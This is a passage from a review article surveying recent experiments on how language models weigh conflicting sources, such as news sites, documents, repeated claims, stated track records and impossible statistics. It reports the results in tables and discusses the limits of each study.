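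Two other explanations are that models misjudge the sites, or that they judge them well enough but don't use the judgment. To separate these, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted models to rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their second answer. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert scores, so the models had some idea which sites were better. Under this prompt, source discernment was about 0.09 using the expert scores, but 0.46 using the models' own ratings.

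The researchers conclude that both failures are substantial, since the correlation of 0.46 is far below 1. The evidence for misjudgment seems stronger. The size of an update also depends on the question and the claim, so even a model that followed its own ratings perfectly would score less than 1, and 0.46 may not be far below what is achievable. The correlation could also overstate the source's influence, because the prompt told the model the claim before asking for the rating. An implausible claim could have both lowered the site's rating and made the model update less, producing a correlation even if the site's name had no effect. Asking for the rating before revealing the claim would show how much of the 0.46 comes from the source.

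The researchers tried three other prompts. Asking the model to check whether its original answer was correct made it keep more correct answers. Asking it to reason step by step improved two of the truth-related measures. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment but worsened truth discernment, because models changed their answers too much and gave up more correct ones.

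The wording of that Bayesian prompt may be the cause. Its instructions were to update "significantly" for highly reliable sources, moderately for moderately reliable ones and minimally for the rest. It referred to the model's earlier answer as the prior but left out how confident the model had been in that answer, although a model that is guessing should update much more than one that is nearly sure.

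The whole experiment is limited because it recorded answers but not probabilities. A model that is 95% sure of 1934 should keep that answer after the regional news site gives 1931, whether the site is right 45% or 90% of the time. Only its confidence should differ. The experiment would record an update of zero in both cases, even if the model had distinguished between them. Low source discernment is therefore not always a mistake. But the models changed their answers in just over half of all trials, and if they had paid much attention to the source, its effect should have been visible in those trials.

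The experiment has other limits. Its claims are fixed multiples of the true value, whereas real errors are often plausible, such as mistaking the year construction of a bridge began for the year it opened. It also gives each site a single reliability score for all subjects. The newest model tested is GPT-5, which OpenAI has since followed with GPT-6 models, so the results may not hold for current systems. Source discernment did not improve from older to newer models, which is a reason to doubt that the problem has gone away, but current models would need to be tested to find out.

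### What users say they want

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 299 American users to rate their agreement with each of the three axioms on a scale from 1 to 9. The sample matched the US population in age and sex. The researchers surveyed 155 people, noticed an inconsistency in the wording of their example for source discernment, and then surveyed another 144. Their main results for source discernment use only the second group.

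Source discernment had the most support, with 96% of the second group above the midpoint of the scale, followed by truth discernment (93%) and correct defence (84%). Most participants also said they would trust a chatbot less if it violated the axioms, with shares ranging from 74% for correct defence to 88% for truth discernment. Answers differed little by political party, income or education.

The survey shows what people want from a chatbot, but two of the axioms, truth discernment and correct defence, describe results that no chatbot can guarantee. A model can't check whether a claim would bring it closer to the truth without already knowing the truth, and it can't be certain that its first answer is correct. A model that is 60% sure of a date should normally accept a different one from a standard reference work, even though it will occasionally give up a correct answer. These two axioms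 are useful for measuring how well a model's policy works over many questions, but a model can use only source discernment to decide what to do in a particular case.

### Documents and users

A user's message, a document or both can also contradict what a model knows. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared these influences in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The models ranged in size from 0.6 billion parameters to the much larger GPT-4o, and they answered multiple-choice questions about common sense or arithmetic.

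For each question, the researchers first recorded the model's answer without outside help. They then added a right or wrong statement from a user, a document or both. User and document statements had the same wording except for the attribution, so any difference in their effect had to come from the attribution.

They measured influence with odds ratios. For example, on the common-sense questions, a correct document multiplied GPT-4o's odds of answering correctly by 10.5, compared with having no document. A correct user statement multiplied them by 7.9, and knowing the answer beforehand by 70. The user therefore had about three quarters of the document's influence (7.9/10.5), and GPT-4o's own knowledge accounted for 79% of the sum of the three ratios.

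By this measure, most models gave more weight to documents than to users, but usually not much more. The user-to-document ratio averaged 0.9 and was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. It ranged from 0.43 for a small Qwen3 model in its reasoning mode to 1.55 for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A statement that a bridge opened in 1931 would therefore influence a typical model slightly more in a document than in a user's message.

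Some of this preference appears during post-training, when developers train a model that can already predict text to follow instructions and hold conversations. The average ratio for the Llama models fell from 1.19 before post-training to 0.85 afterwards, a shift from preferring users to preferring documents. In Qwen3 it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may favour authoritative sources.

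When models answered a question wrongly and a user or document gave the right answer, they adopted it 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the question set and the source. But when they answered correctly and the outside statement was wrong, they kept their answer only 31% to 41% of the time. The researchers call a model "impressionable" if it accepts at least half of the corrections but resists fewer than half of the wrong statements. By this definition, 67% to 96% of the models were impressionable.

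These models gave up their correct answers much more often than the models tested by Ashkinaze and colleagues, which gave up only 28%. This is probably partly because the wrong option in a multiple-choice question is designed to be tempting, whereas a number three times too large is often easy to reject. Many of the 27 models were also small. And a model that picks the right option by luck has no good basis for keeping it. Without reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered only 32% of the arithmetic questions correctly, so some of its correct answers were guesses.

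Reasoning can make a model rely more on its own knowledge. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the arithmetic questions rose from 50% to 95%, and its own knowledge's share of the total influence rose from 26% to 57%. On common-sense questions, where reasoning hardly improved accuracy, that share rose only from 31% to 34%. A model depends less on sources when it can work out the answer, but reasoning alone can't supply obscure facts, such as the date a little-known bridge opened.

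The researchers also fine-tuned models on examples that mixed right and wrong statements from users and documents. They report that this made the models significantly better at telling helpful statements from harmful ones. But the users and documents had no names or track records, so the study can't show whether models would favour a good document over a bad one.

### Evidence that looks strong or weak

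An experimenter can describe evidence as more or less reliable instead of naming a site. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) did this in *From Evidence to Belief* with GPT-3.5 Turbo and a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. For each science question, they generated two texts that both contained the right answer. In one pair, the stronger text came from a reputable authority and the weaker one from an anonymous online post or an individual. Other pairs contrasted detailed texts with general ones, recent findings with older ones, and controlled experiments with a witness's observation.

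The researchers measured confidence in three ways. They asked the model to state it as a number, calculated it from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, and checked how often the model repeated its answer when asked several times. Across the four kinds of pair, stronger evidence significantly raised the stated confidence and the consistency of repeated answers, but did not raise the word probabilities. Whether a model's confidence appears to reflect the strength of the evidence therefore depends partly on how one measures it.

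More confidence did not always mean more accuracy. When the researchers measured stated confidence, models were more confident but less accurate with a reputable source than with an anonymous one. The same was true of detailed texts compared with general ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that too much detail can make the answer harder to extract. Texts that cited recent findings or controlled experiments raised both confidence and accuracy.

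Both texts always contained the right answer, so this test shows whether models notice signs of reliability, but not whether they resist an unreliable source that is wrong. The researchers tested that separately by giving models evidence that conflicted with the correct answers to science, trivia and arithmetic questions. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence fell from 92.5% to 87.5% and its accuracy from 73% to 67.5%. But when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo read false working for arithmetic questions, its confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

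Another kind of evidence gave the correct answer but justified it with a guess or a vague memory, as a forum post might. On science questions, this evidence raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 88%, although the model's stated confidence fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.2%. The researchers count this as a failure because the model used unreliable evidence and its confidence didn't properly reflect that. The fall in confidence could also be a sensible response to a guess. The test can't settle this because every guess in it was correct.

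### How firmly a model holds a reported belief

Two models can give the same answer and still respond differently to the next piece of evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 may both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads, but one more toss should change the first person's estimate much more. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the current estimate the "content" of a belief and define the belief's "weight" as the number of new observations it is worth.

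They measured weight by giving a model some information about a coin, adding m new tosses, and asking for an estimate. They fitted the estimates with the equation

estimate = c + aπ + Sκ

where π is the share of heads in the original information, κ is the share in the new tosses, and c is a constant. The coefficient a measures how much of the old belief remains, and S how much the new tosses matter. The weight is w = m × a/S. A Bayesian who has no initial opinion about the coin and has seen 64 tosses would have a = 0.780 and S = 0.195 after 16 more. This gives a weight of 16 × 0.780/0.195 = 64, exactly the number of tosses seen.

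Nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) did not behave like this. Depending on the model and the question, they treated a written-out record of 64 tosses as worth 20 to 53 tosses, and a summary of the same record as worth 9 to 151. The largest model (397 billion parameters) came no closer to 64 than the smallest (8 billion). But three models that reasoned before answering treated both the record and the summary as worth 58 to 67 tosses, because they wrote down the counts and added the new ones. Of three newer commercial systems, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the record's weight.

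In another test, the researchers gave six of the open-weight models a source's estimate of the probability of heads and said that the source's earlier reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. They then added 16 new tosses. The prompt supplied the source's track record, so the test didn't depend on the models' prior knowledge of its reputation.

A Bayesian could treat such a source as right with a probability equal to its track record and otherwise uninformative. If a source reports a 75% chance of heads, the Bayesian's estimate should be about 74% if the source has a 95% track record and 64% if it has a 55% track record. If only 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the probability that the 95% source is right falls to about 1%, and the estimate should drop to about 28% for both sources. The track record should therefore affect the estimate at first but make almost no difference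 once the evidence clearly contradicts the report.

The table compares four of the models with this standard. The first two columns of figures show how strongly the estimate followed the source's report before the new tosses, where 1 means completely. The last two show what fraction of that influence remained afterwards, averaged over different reports and tosses.

| Reader | 95% source, before | 55% source, before | 95% source, kept | 55% source, kept |
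|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.88 | 0.74 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | no discount | no discount | 0.77 | 0.30 |

All four models discounted the 55% source far too little at the start and kept too much of both reports after the tosses, though each treated the better source as better at some point. Li and colleagues regard Qwen3-32B as the only model that both discounted the weaker source and gave up its report when the tosses contradicted it. Gemma-3-12B also gave the weaker source less weight, but didn't drop its report when the evidence contradicted it. Llama-3.1-8B made no distinction between the sources and kept both reports.

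Most of these models therefore responded to a stated track record, but the 13 models in the news-site experiment hardly responded to a site's name. This fits the evidence that misjudging sources is a large part of that problem, although the two experiments used different models and very different tasks. A chatbot might make better use of the regional news site if told that the site is right 70% of the time, but it could still trust the site too much.

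The results also depended on the question's wording. Those in the table come from asking how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. The researchers also asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, which should give the same answer. With this wording, Qwen3-8B did discount the weaker source immediately, following its report with a strength of 0.60, compared with 1.11 for the better source. After the new tosses, it kept between 20% and 27% of either report. Llama-3.1-8B, which had not revised either report under the original question, now kept only about 40% of each.

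## What happens when sources contradict each other

A web search about an obscure bridge may return a regional news article that dates it to 1931 and a forum post that dates it to 1934. If the model has no information about the bridge from training, its choice depends on who wrote each text and how the text presents its claim. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models ranked types of source in a sensible order, but many reversed that order when a text appeared twice. They also rated texts as more credible for including statistics that could not be correct, and some ignored track records that they had read and understood.

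### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues started with 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities. They changed one attribute at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters, to an equally plausible value. This gave them 7,440 pairs of descriptions that contradicted each other on a single fact. Every description was a table, so writing style could not influence which one a model chose.

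The researchers also invented the sources. Government agencies had names such as "Civil Registry of [fictional town]," and newspapers combined a fictional place name with a typical title such as "Herald." Private individuals had common American names, and social media users had handles such as @GrantedMortal7505.

The 13 open-weight models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each model read two contradictory tables and had to choose answer A or B. The researchers recorded the probability of each letter, first without sources and then with a source named for each table. The source preference (SP) is the difference:

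SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

For example, a model might give 1931 a probability of 55% when neither table has a source, and 70% when the table with 1931 comes from a newspaper and the table with 1934 comes from a social media user. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives a preference for the newspaper of 15 percentage points and removes any tendency to favour 1931 for other reasons. The researchers averaged this difference over all pairs. They presented each pair in both orders because a table's position can also affect the choice.

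All 13 models preferred a table with a named source, even a social media user, to one marked "No source available". Each model also ranked the four source types consistently, so one that preferred government agencies to newspapers and newspapers to social media users also preferred agencies to social media users. Eleven models placed government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The combined ranking had agencies first, newspapers second, and the two kinds of individual together at the bottom.

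These preferences were consistent but not always large. In Gemma 3 4B, a government agency had an advantage of 29.6 points over a table without a source, but only 3.4 points over a social media user.

When comparing sources of the same type, the models favoured newspapers with a higher stated circulation and users with more followers. Most also slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the person or building in question, so the regional news site might have a small advantage from being local. Academic titles, age and gender had similarly weak effects.

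A model's answer about which of two sources was more credible did not always predict which source's table it chose. In 139 of 195 comparisons across models and kinds of source, the stated preference pointed the same way as the model's choices but was significantly stronger. In 38, it pointed the opposite way. A developer who asks a chatbot how credible its sources are can therefore be misled about how it will use them.

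Since the two values were equally plausible, a model could reasonably have declined to choose. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it. The three OLMo 2 models gave it a probability of about 1% or less. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59% without sources and 46% with them. Even with this option, 11 of the 13 models ranked the four types of source in the same order as before.

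### A table that appears twice

The researchers then gave the weakest type of source more support. A government agency supplied one table, and social media users supplied the contradictory one in three different ways:

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |
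| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

The change is measured from a baseline with one table from each side. The first two rows contain the same evidence, two users against one agency, but only the repeated table reversed the preference. The third row contains only one user, yet the effect was almost as large, so the second user added only about 4 points to the effect of repetition. A copy provides no new evidence, so by Bayes' theorem the third figure should have been zero.

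Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither claim had a source, which suggests that naming sources weakens the effect somewhat. This matters for web search, where one news-agency report can appear on many sites. If a search returned the forum post about the bridge twice and the regional site's article once, a model could choose 1934 because of the repetition alone.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They then trained Gemma 3 4B to resist repetition. The original model served as a fixed teacher, and a copy with a small set of trainable parameters was the student. Training reduced this quantity:

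L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. The first term keeps the student's source preferences close to the teacher's. The second pushes the student to handle a conflict that includes a repeated table the way the teacher handles the same conflict without the repetition.

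The researchers trained the student on conflicts between newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, prompting it to consider credibility. In the published version of the study, Schuster and colleagues report that the training and prompt together reduced repetition bias by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Both figures come from the comparison between a government agency and a table without a source, where the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points and the preference for the agency fell from 29.6 to 21.5. Against a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

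This remedy may not work as well on real web pages. The researchers tested it on one small model, in a setting where a program could have deleted the duplicate tables. Web pages often repeat a claim in different words, and a second page may rest on a separate observation. After training, the student treated two tables from two users more like a single table that named both. That is an improvement if the second user copied the first, but it could lead a model to undervalue independent confirmation.

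### Track records stated in the prompt

A source's type, such as newspaper, doesn't show how often that particular source is right. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models this information directly. They wrote 500 fictional cases in which two observers disagree about a simple fact, such as whether a reference binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. The prompt described eight earlier reports by each observer and the results of later trusted checks. One observer had been right seven times out of eight, and the other four times.

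The researchers then swapped the two records and left the rest of the case unchanged. If the observers support candidates A and B, the effect of the swap is

P(model chooses B | B's observer has the better record) − P(model chooses B | A's observer has the better record)

In separate requests, they asked which observer had the better record. The table gives results for seven of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases:

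| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 1 point |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All seven models could almost always tell which record was better, but Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice based on that, and GPT-6 Sol always did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of record quality stayed just as small when Zhang and colleagues counted only cases where it had correctly identified the better record in both versions, so a failure to understand the records can't explain its choices.

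However, the models understood less than these percentages suggest. When both observers had been right equally often, Qwen3.5-27B never chose the option that their records were equal. In a follow-up test, it gave the exact number of correct reports for both observers only 54.5% of the time.

A reader who initially thought the binder was equally likely to be in either cabinet should always follow the better observer, as GPT-6 Sol did. On a question with two possible answers, a source that is right half the time provides no evidence, while one that is right seven times out of eight multiplies the odds of its answer by 7. But each case also included a trusted record of where the binder was earlier in the day. A reader who thought the odds were more than 7 to 1 that it had stayed there should choose that cabinet in both versions.

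Zhang and colleagues therefore treat neither choice as correct. A low score means that the track record did not affect the choice, which could be reasonable if the model had a strong prior. That explanation seems weak for the models that scored near zero, because they would need a strong prior in nearly every case, and the cases ranged from schedules to delivery routes. The experiment also recorded only the choice, so a model whose probability for the upper cabinet fell from 90% to 60% would still choose it and score zero.

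Other features of the prompt could matter much more than the record. Changing the order of the two reports, but not the times of the events they described, altered Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points and had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol. When the prompt also included a trusted record that settled the question, all seven models in the table chose correctly at least 96% of the time.

### Several reports from one observation

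The same benchmark tests whether models notice that two reports share an origin. The researchers first repeated one report, then had a second speaker pass on the same underlying record, and finally gave the second speaker a separate record. The table shows how many percentage points the models' choices shifted at each step.

| Model | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same record | Second speaker, separate record |
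|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2 | 6 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | 42 |
| Grok 4.3 | −3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7 | 8 | 20 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to treating the reports as a Bayesian would. It hardly reacted to a repeated or relayed report but changed its choice in most cases when the second speaker had separate evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 gave some weight to repetition alone. GPT-6 Sol gave a report less weight when it appeared twice, possibly because it treated the repetition as suspicious, although the experiment did not test this.

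Repetition influenced these models much less than it did those in Schuster's experiment. They are newer, and most are probably larger, but the prompts also differed. Zhang's prompts identified the original record each message came from, which made it possible to tell when two messages came from the same observation. Web pages seldom provide this information.

A model's reaction to shared origin can also depend on what else the prompt contains. In another part of the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues varied track records, the clarity of the evidence and shared origin together. Separate records then changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than 1 point, compared with 42 in the table, while better track records changed them by 94. Track records probably decided so many cases that shared origin could affect few others. For GPT-5.4, separate records had the larger effect, at 70 points compared with 11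 for track records. A test that varied only one of these factors would have made either model look careless or sophisticated, depending on which factor it varied.

### Telling a model how to weigh the evidence

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the evidence better. They added one of four texts before the question. The first was irrelevant text of similar length, the second restated the relevant facts in prose, and the third organised the same facts in a structured record. The fourth added a general rule to that record. Under this rule, the model should consider historical reliability, the quality of the current evidence, independence and the time of events. It should not count repeated reports from the same evidence as independent, or let the order of the text decide the answer.

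These were the effects of swapping the two track records, in percentage points, over all 500 cases:

| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Structured record and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, and the rule helped them much more, but the format made little difference to them. The rule contained no information about the case, so these models must already have had what they needed to use the track records. Qwen3.5-9B still did not use the records, but the rule helped it distinguish shared from separate evidence, increasing that effect from 36 to 58 points.

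The rule may simply have made the larger models follow the first item on its list. It does not say how much weight each consideration should get, so the result is not evidence of calibrated trust. As a side effect, the rule reduced Qwen3.5-27B's response to the timing of events by 12 points. All three models still answered correctly whenever a trusted record settled the question.

### Statistics that cannot be correct

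A source without a known record can still look careful. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models check the numbers that make a report look rigorous. They wrote workplace message threads in which four sources gave estimates and an analyst's estimate often differed from the rest. The threads were about a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease. The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and OLMo 3.1 Think.

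The analyst's message made a bare claim, described a sound method without statistics, described the same method with valid statistics, or described it with statistics that the study could not have produced. Two further versions described a method unsuited to the question. In one of the impossible reports, the analyst estimated retention at 75% from 2,400 customers. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst instead reported 74.97% to 75.03%, which would require a sample of several million.

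Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with the source preference index:

SPI = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

If the other sources average 82%, the analyst says 49%, and the model answers 55%, the index is (55 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.82. A value of 0 means the model's answer matches the average of the other sources, and 1 means it matches the analyst's figure.

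When the analyst contradicted all the other sources, describing a sound method greatly increased the analyst's influence, and adding valid statistics increased it further. Adding impossible statistics instead produced about 74% as much further increase. For example, if valid statistics raised the index from 0.50 to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.57. Jargon about an unsuitable method added very little influence. The models therefore distinguished suitable from unsuitable methods, but mostly failed to discount impossible statistics when the method was suitable.

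The models could often find the same errors when they reviewed the analyst's message alone. When prompted for a statistical review, they criticised every message, including the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted only answers that identified the specific error. At least 95% of answers identified the confidence interval error. Five models identified the disease error in 75% to 97% of their answers, and GPT-5.4 did so in 20%. No model found the advertising error more than 23% of the time. That error was a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in which seven of 14 regions saw the campaign. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven regions from 14, so the p-value could not be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

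The 74% figure combines all three topics, whose results differ widely. The next table shows how often three models named the error when they saw the message alone, alongside the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence in the thread. With equal influence, each source's share would be 25%.

| Topic and model | Error named alone | No statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
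|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Retention, Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Retention, GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Advertising, Opus 4.5 | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Advertising, Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 77% | 87% | 88% |
| Advertising, GPT-5.4 | 23% | 67% | 72% | 76% |
| Disease, Opus 4.5 | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Disease, Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
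| Disease, GPT-5.4 | 20% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

These shares average over threads with different amounts of agreement, so they can't be compared exactly with the 74%. Still, they show that on retention these three models gave impossible statistics almost no credit beyond what the method had earned. On advertising, the models gave full credit, but they mostly couldn't recognise that error even when asked to look for it. Opus and Sonnet on disease are the clearest cases of a model failing to use an ability it had.

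The analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater measurements and clinical cases, which is better described as very implausible than impossible. Pradhan and Goley put the theoretical ceiling at about 0.75 but the highest published value at about 0.87, so the ceiling can't be strict.

Models sometimes recognised an error but still accepted the source. On retention, Sonnet questioned the confidence interval in its written reasoning in 29% of threads, but still endorsed the analyst in 48% of those. In one such thread, it called the interval suspicious and then estimated 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's 49% and far from the 82% that the other sources supported. This may be reasonable if the model considered the rest of the method sound, but an impossible result is also a reason to trust the report's other figures less.

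The researchers also looked for signs of the error in the internal activations of the Qwen and OLMo models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate valid from impossible statistics on one topic and then tested them on another. When the models saw the message alone, the probes' average separation score was 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo, where 0.5 is chance. When the models saw the message in the thread, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. Pradhan and Goley conclude that combining sources suppresses the signal.

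The drop is striking, but the probes may not have detected a general signal that a number is invalid. Probes trained on retention or advertising often labelled the disease reports backwards, and the separation score counts consistently reversed answers as success. The probes also examined only the last position of the prompt, so information about the error could have remained at the position of the statistic.

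Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions. A general request to evaluate sources critically had little effect. A request to check that the statistics were consistent reduced trust in bad numbers, but usually in good ones too. The last instruction was a checklist that named the exact kinds of error to look for, which a developer could not normally know in advance. The table gives the analyst's influence on the SPI scale before and after the checklist:

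| Model | Impossible, before | Impossible, after | Valid, before | Valid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The checklist made Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 trust valid statistics less, and it made Qwen and OLMo trust impossible ones more. But the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models (from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus), so they became more selective, although several lost a good deal of justified trust. Pradhan and Goley describe the overall result of prompting as blanket scepticism without selective judgment, which is too harsh for the checklist.

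### Text that a model should ignore

Sometimes a model should leave a source out. *The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy Test; Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examines whether models can do this, dividing sources into three categories. Trustworthy sources have editors who check factual claims, as encyclopedias and respected newspapers do. Potentially trustworthy sources, such as forums and blogs, often contain jokes, anecdotes and misinformation. Objectively untrustworthy sources are fiction or have no attribution.

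GPT-4o wrote documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in seven styles: *Encyclopedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan-fiction site, and rambling conspiratorial texts with no known source. Each document came with a web address or the label "unknown". The prompt mixed the relevant documents with unrelated web pages and told models to judge the quality of sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

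In one task, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, and the model should have said that it didn't know. In another, a good and a bad source gave slightly different numbers, and the model should have followed the good one. The last task was to write a factual summary without using information that appeared only in the bad source. These are some of the error rates:

| Task and relevant documents | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
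|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from 4chan only | 99.5% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Answer from fan fiction only | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Choose between *Britannica* and Reddit | 27.7% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| Choose between *Britannica* and fan fiction | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Summarise from *Britannica* and Reddit | 60.2% | 57.3% | 60.8% |
| Summarise from *Britannica* and fan fiction | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

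The results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, differ most between tasks. It nearly always chose the encyclopedia over the fan fiction when it had both, but when fan fiction was the only document with an answer, it repeated that answer almost every time. It could evidently pick out the better of two sources but did not reject a poor source when that was all it had. If it handles medium-credibility sources the same way, its reliance on one would depend heavily on whether the search also found something better.

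Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer more often than the others, but it also made mistakes after recognising a bad source. For one summary, it noted in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and needs caution, but the finished text still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that models often gave an early warning about a source and then gradually stopped applying it.

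Document order also affected some models. Llama 3.3 70B did better when the trustworthy document came first, and GPT-4o generally did better when it came last. Larger models within a family were not consistently better than smaller ones, but models that reasoned before answering made far fewer mistakes when two sources conflicted.

The researchers repeated the test of conflicting sources with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. They inserted conflicting versions of a harmless detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into each pair. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents to 28.8%, and Gemini's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that two news articles are harder to tell apart than a newspaper article and a 4chan post. When they asked Gemini why it had declined to answer, it identified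 Reuters as more trustworthy in most cases.

The summary task is too strict for medium-credibility sources. It counts any use of a fact found only on Reddit as an error, although a forum post can be useful evidence if nothing better is available and the summary names it as the source. The short-answer tasks didn't allow for naming the source either, because they instructed the model to write only the answer. The high error rates with fan fiction and anonymous texts are harder to excuse. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier and have successors, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

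### Why the findings differ

Schuster and colleagues reported that every model they tested ranked types of source, but in the experiment with 132 news sites, a site's reliability hardly affected how far models changed their answers. Both experiments included the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, so the designs must explain at least part of the disagreement. None of the researchers varied the design features one at a time in the same models, so the explanations below are inferences.

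One explanation is that Schuster's sources differ in type, and their names show it. A model can guess that a "Civil Registry" is more reliable than @GrantedMortal7505 without knowing either one. The 132 real outlets were all news sites, so a model has to know their reputations to tell them apart. Two results fit this explanation. Circulation influenced the models in Schuster's newspaper tests when the prompt stated it, and most models performed worse on real news articles in the SMeL Test.

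When a source's track record is stated, the model doesn't have to recall the source's reputation. This helps explain why GPT-6 Sol always followed the better observer. But stating the record can't be enough on its own, because Qwen3.8-27B had the same information and never changed its choice. In the coin-toss experiment by Li, Wu and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B did respond to a stated record, though too weakly. In that experiment it gave an estimate, which can change slightly, whereas in Zhang's it had to choose between two candidates. A small difference in trust may have shifted its estimates without being large enough to change any choice.

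How far a source should move a model also depends on what the model believed beforehand. Suppose a source's name gives its claim a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A model that considers two invented values equally likely should raise the probability of the one the source gives from 50% to 60%, and Schuster's measure would record a change of 10 points. A model that assigns 1934 a probability of 95% should lower it to about 93% when such a source gives 1931. The news-site experiment recorded only the revised number, which would still be 1934, so it would show no change.

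That experiment also measured numerical revisions, which could depend much more on the size and plausibility of the claim than on its source. In Schuster's experiment, the two values were equally plausible and the model had no prior knowledge of the answer, so even a weak preference for one source could be measured. Some preferences were weak, such as Gemma 3 4B's 3.4-point preference for a government agency over a social media user. That is enough to rank the two sources, but it would rarely change an answer the model already favored.

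## How trust in sources is learned in training and supplied at answer time

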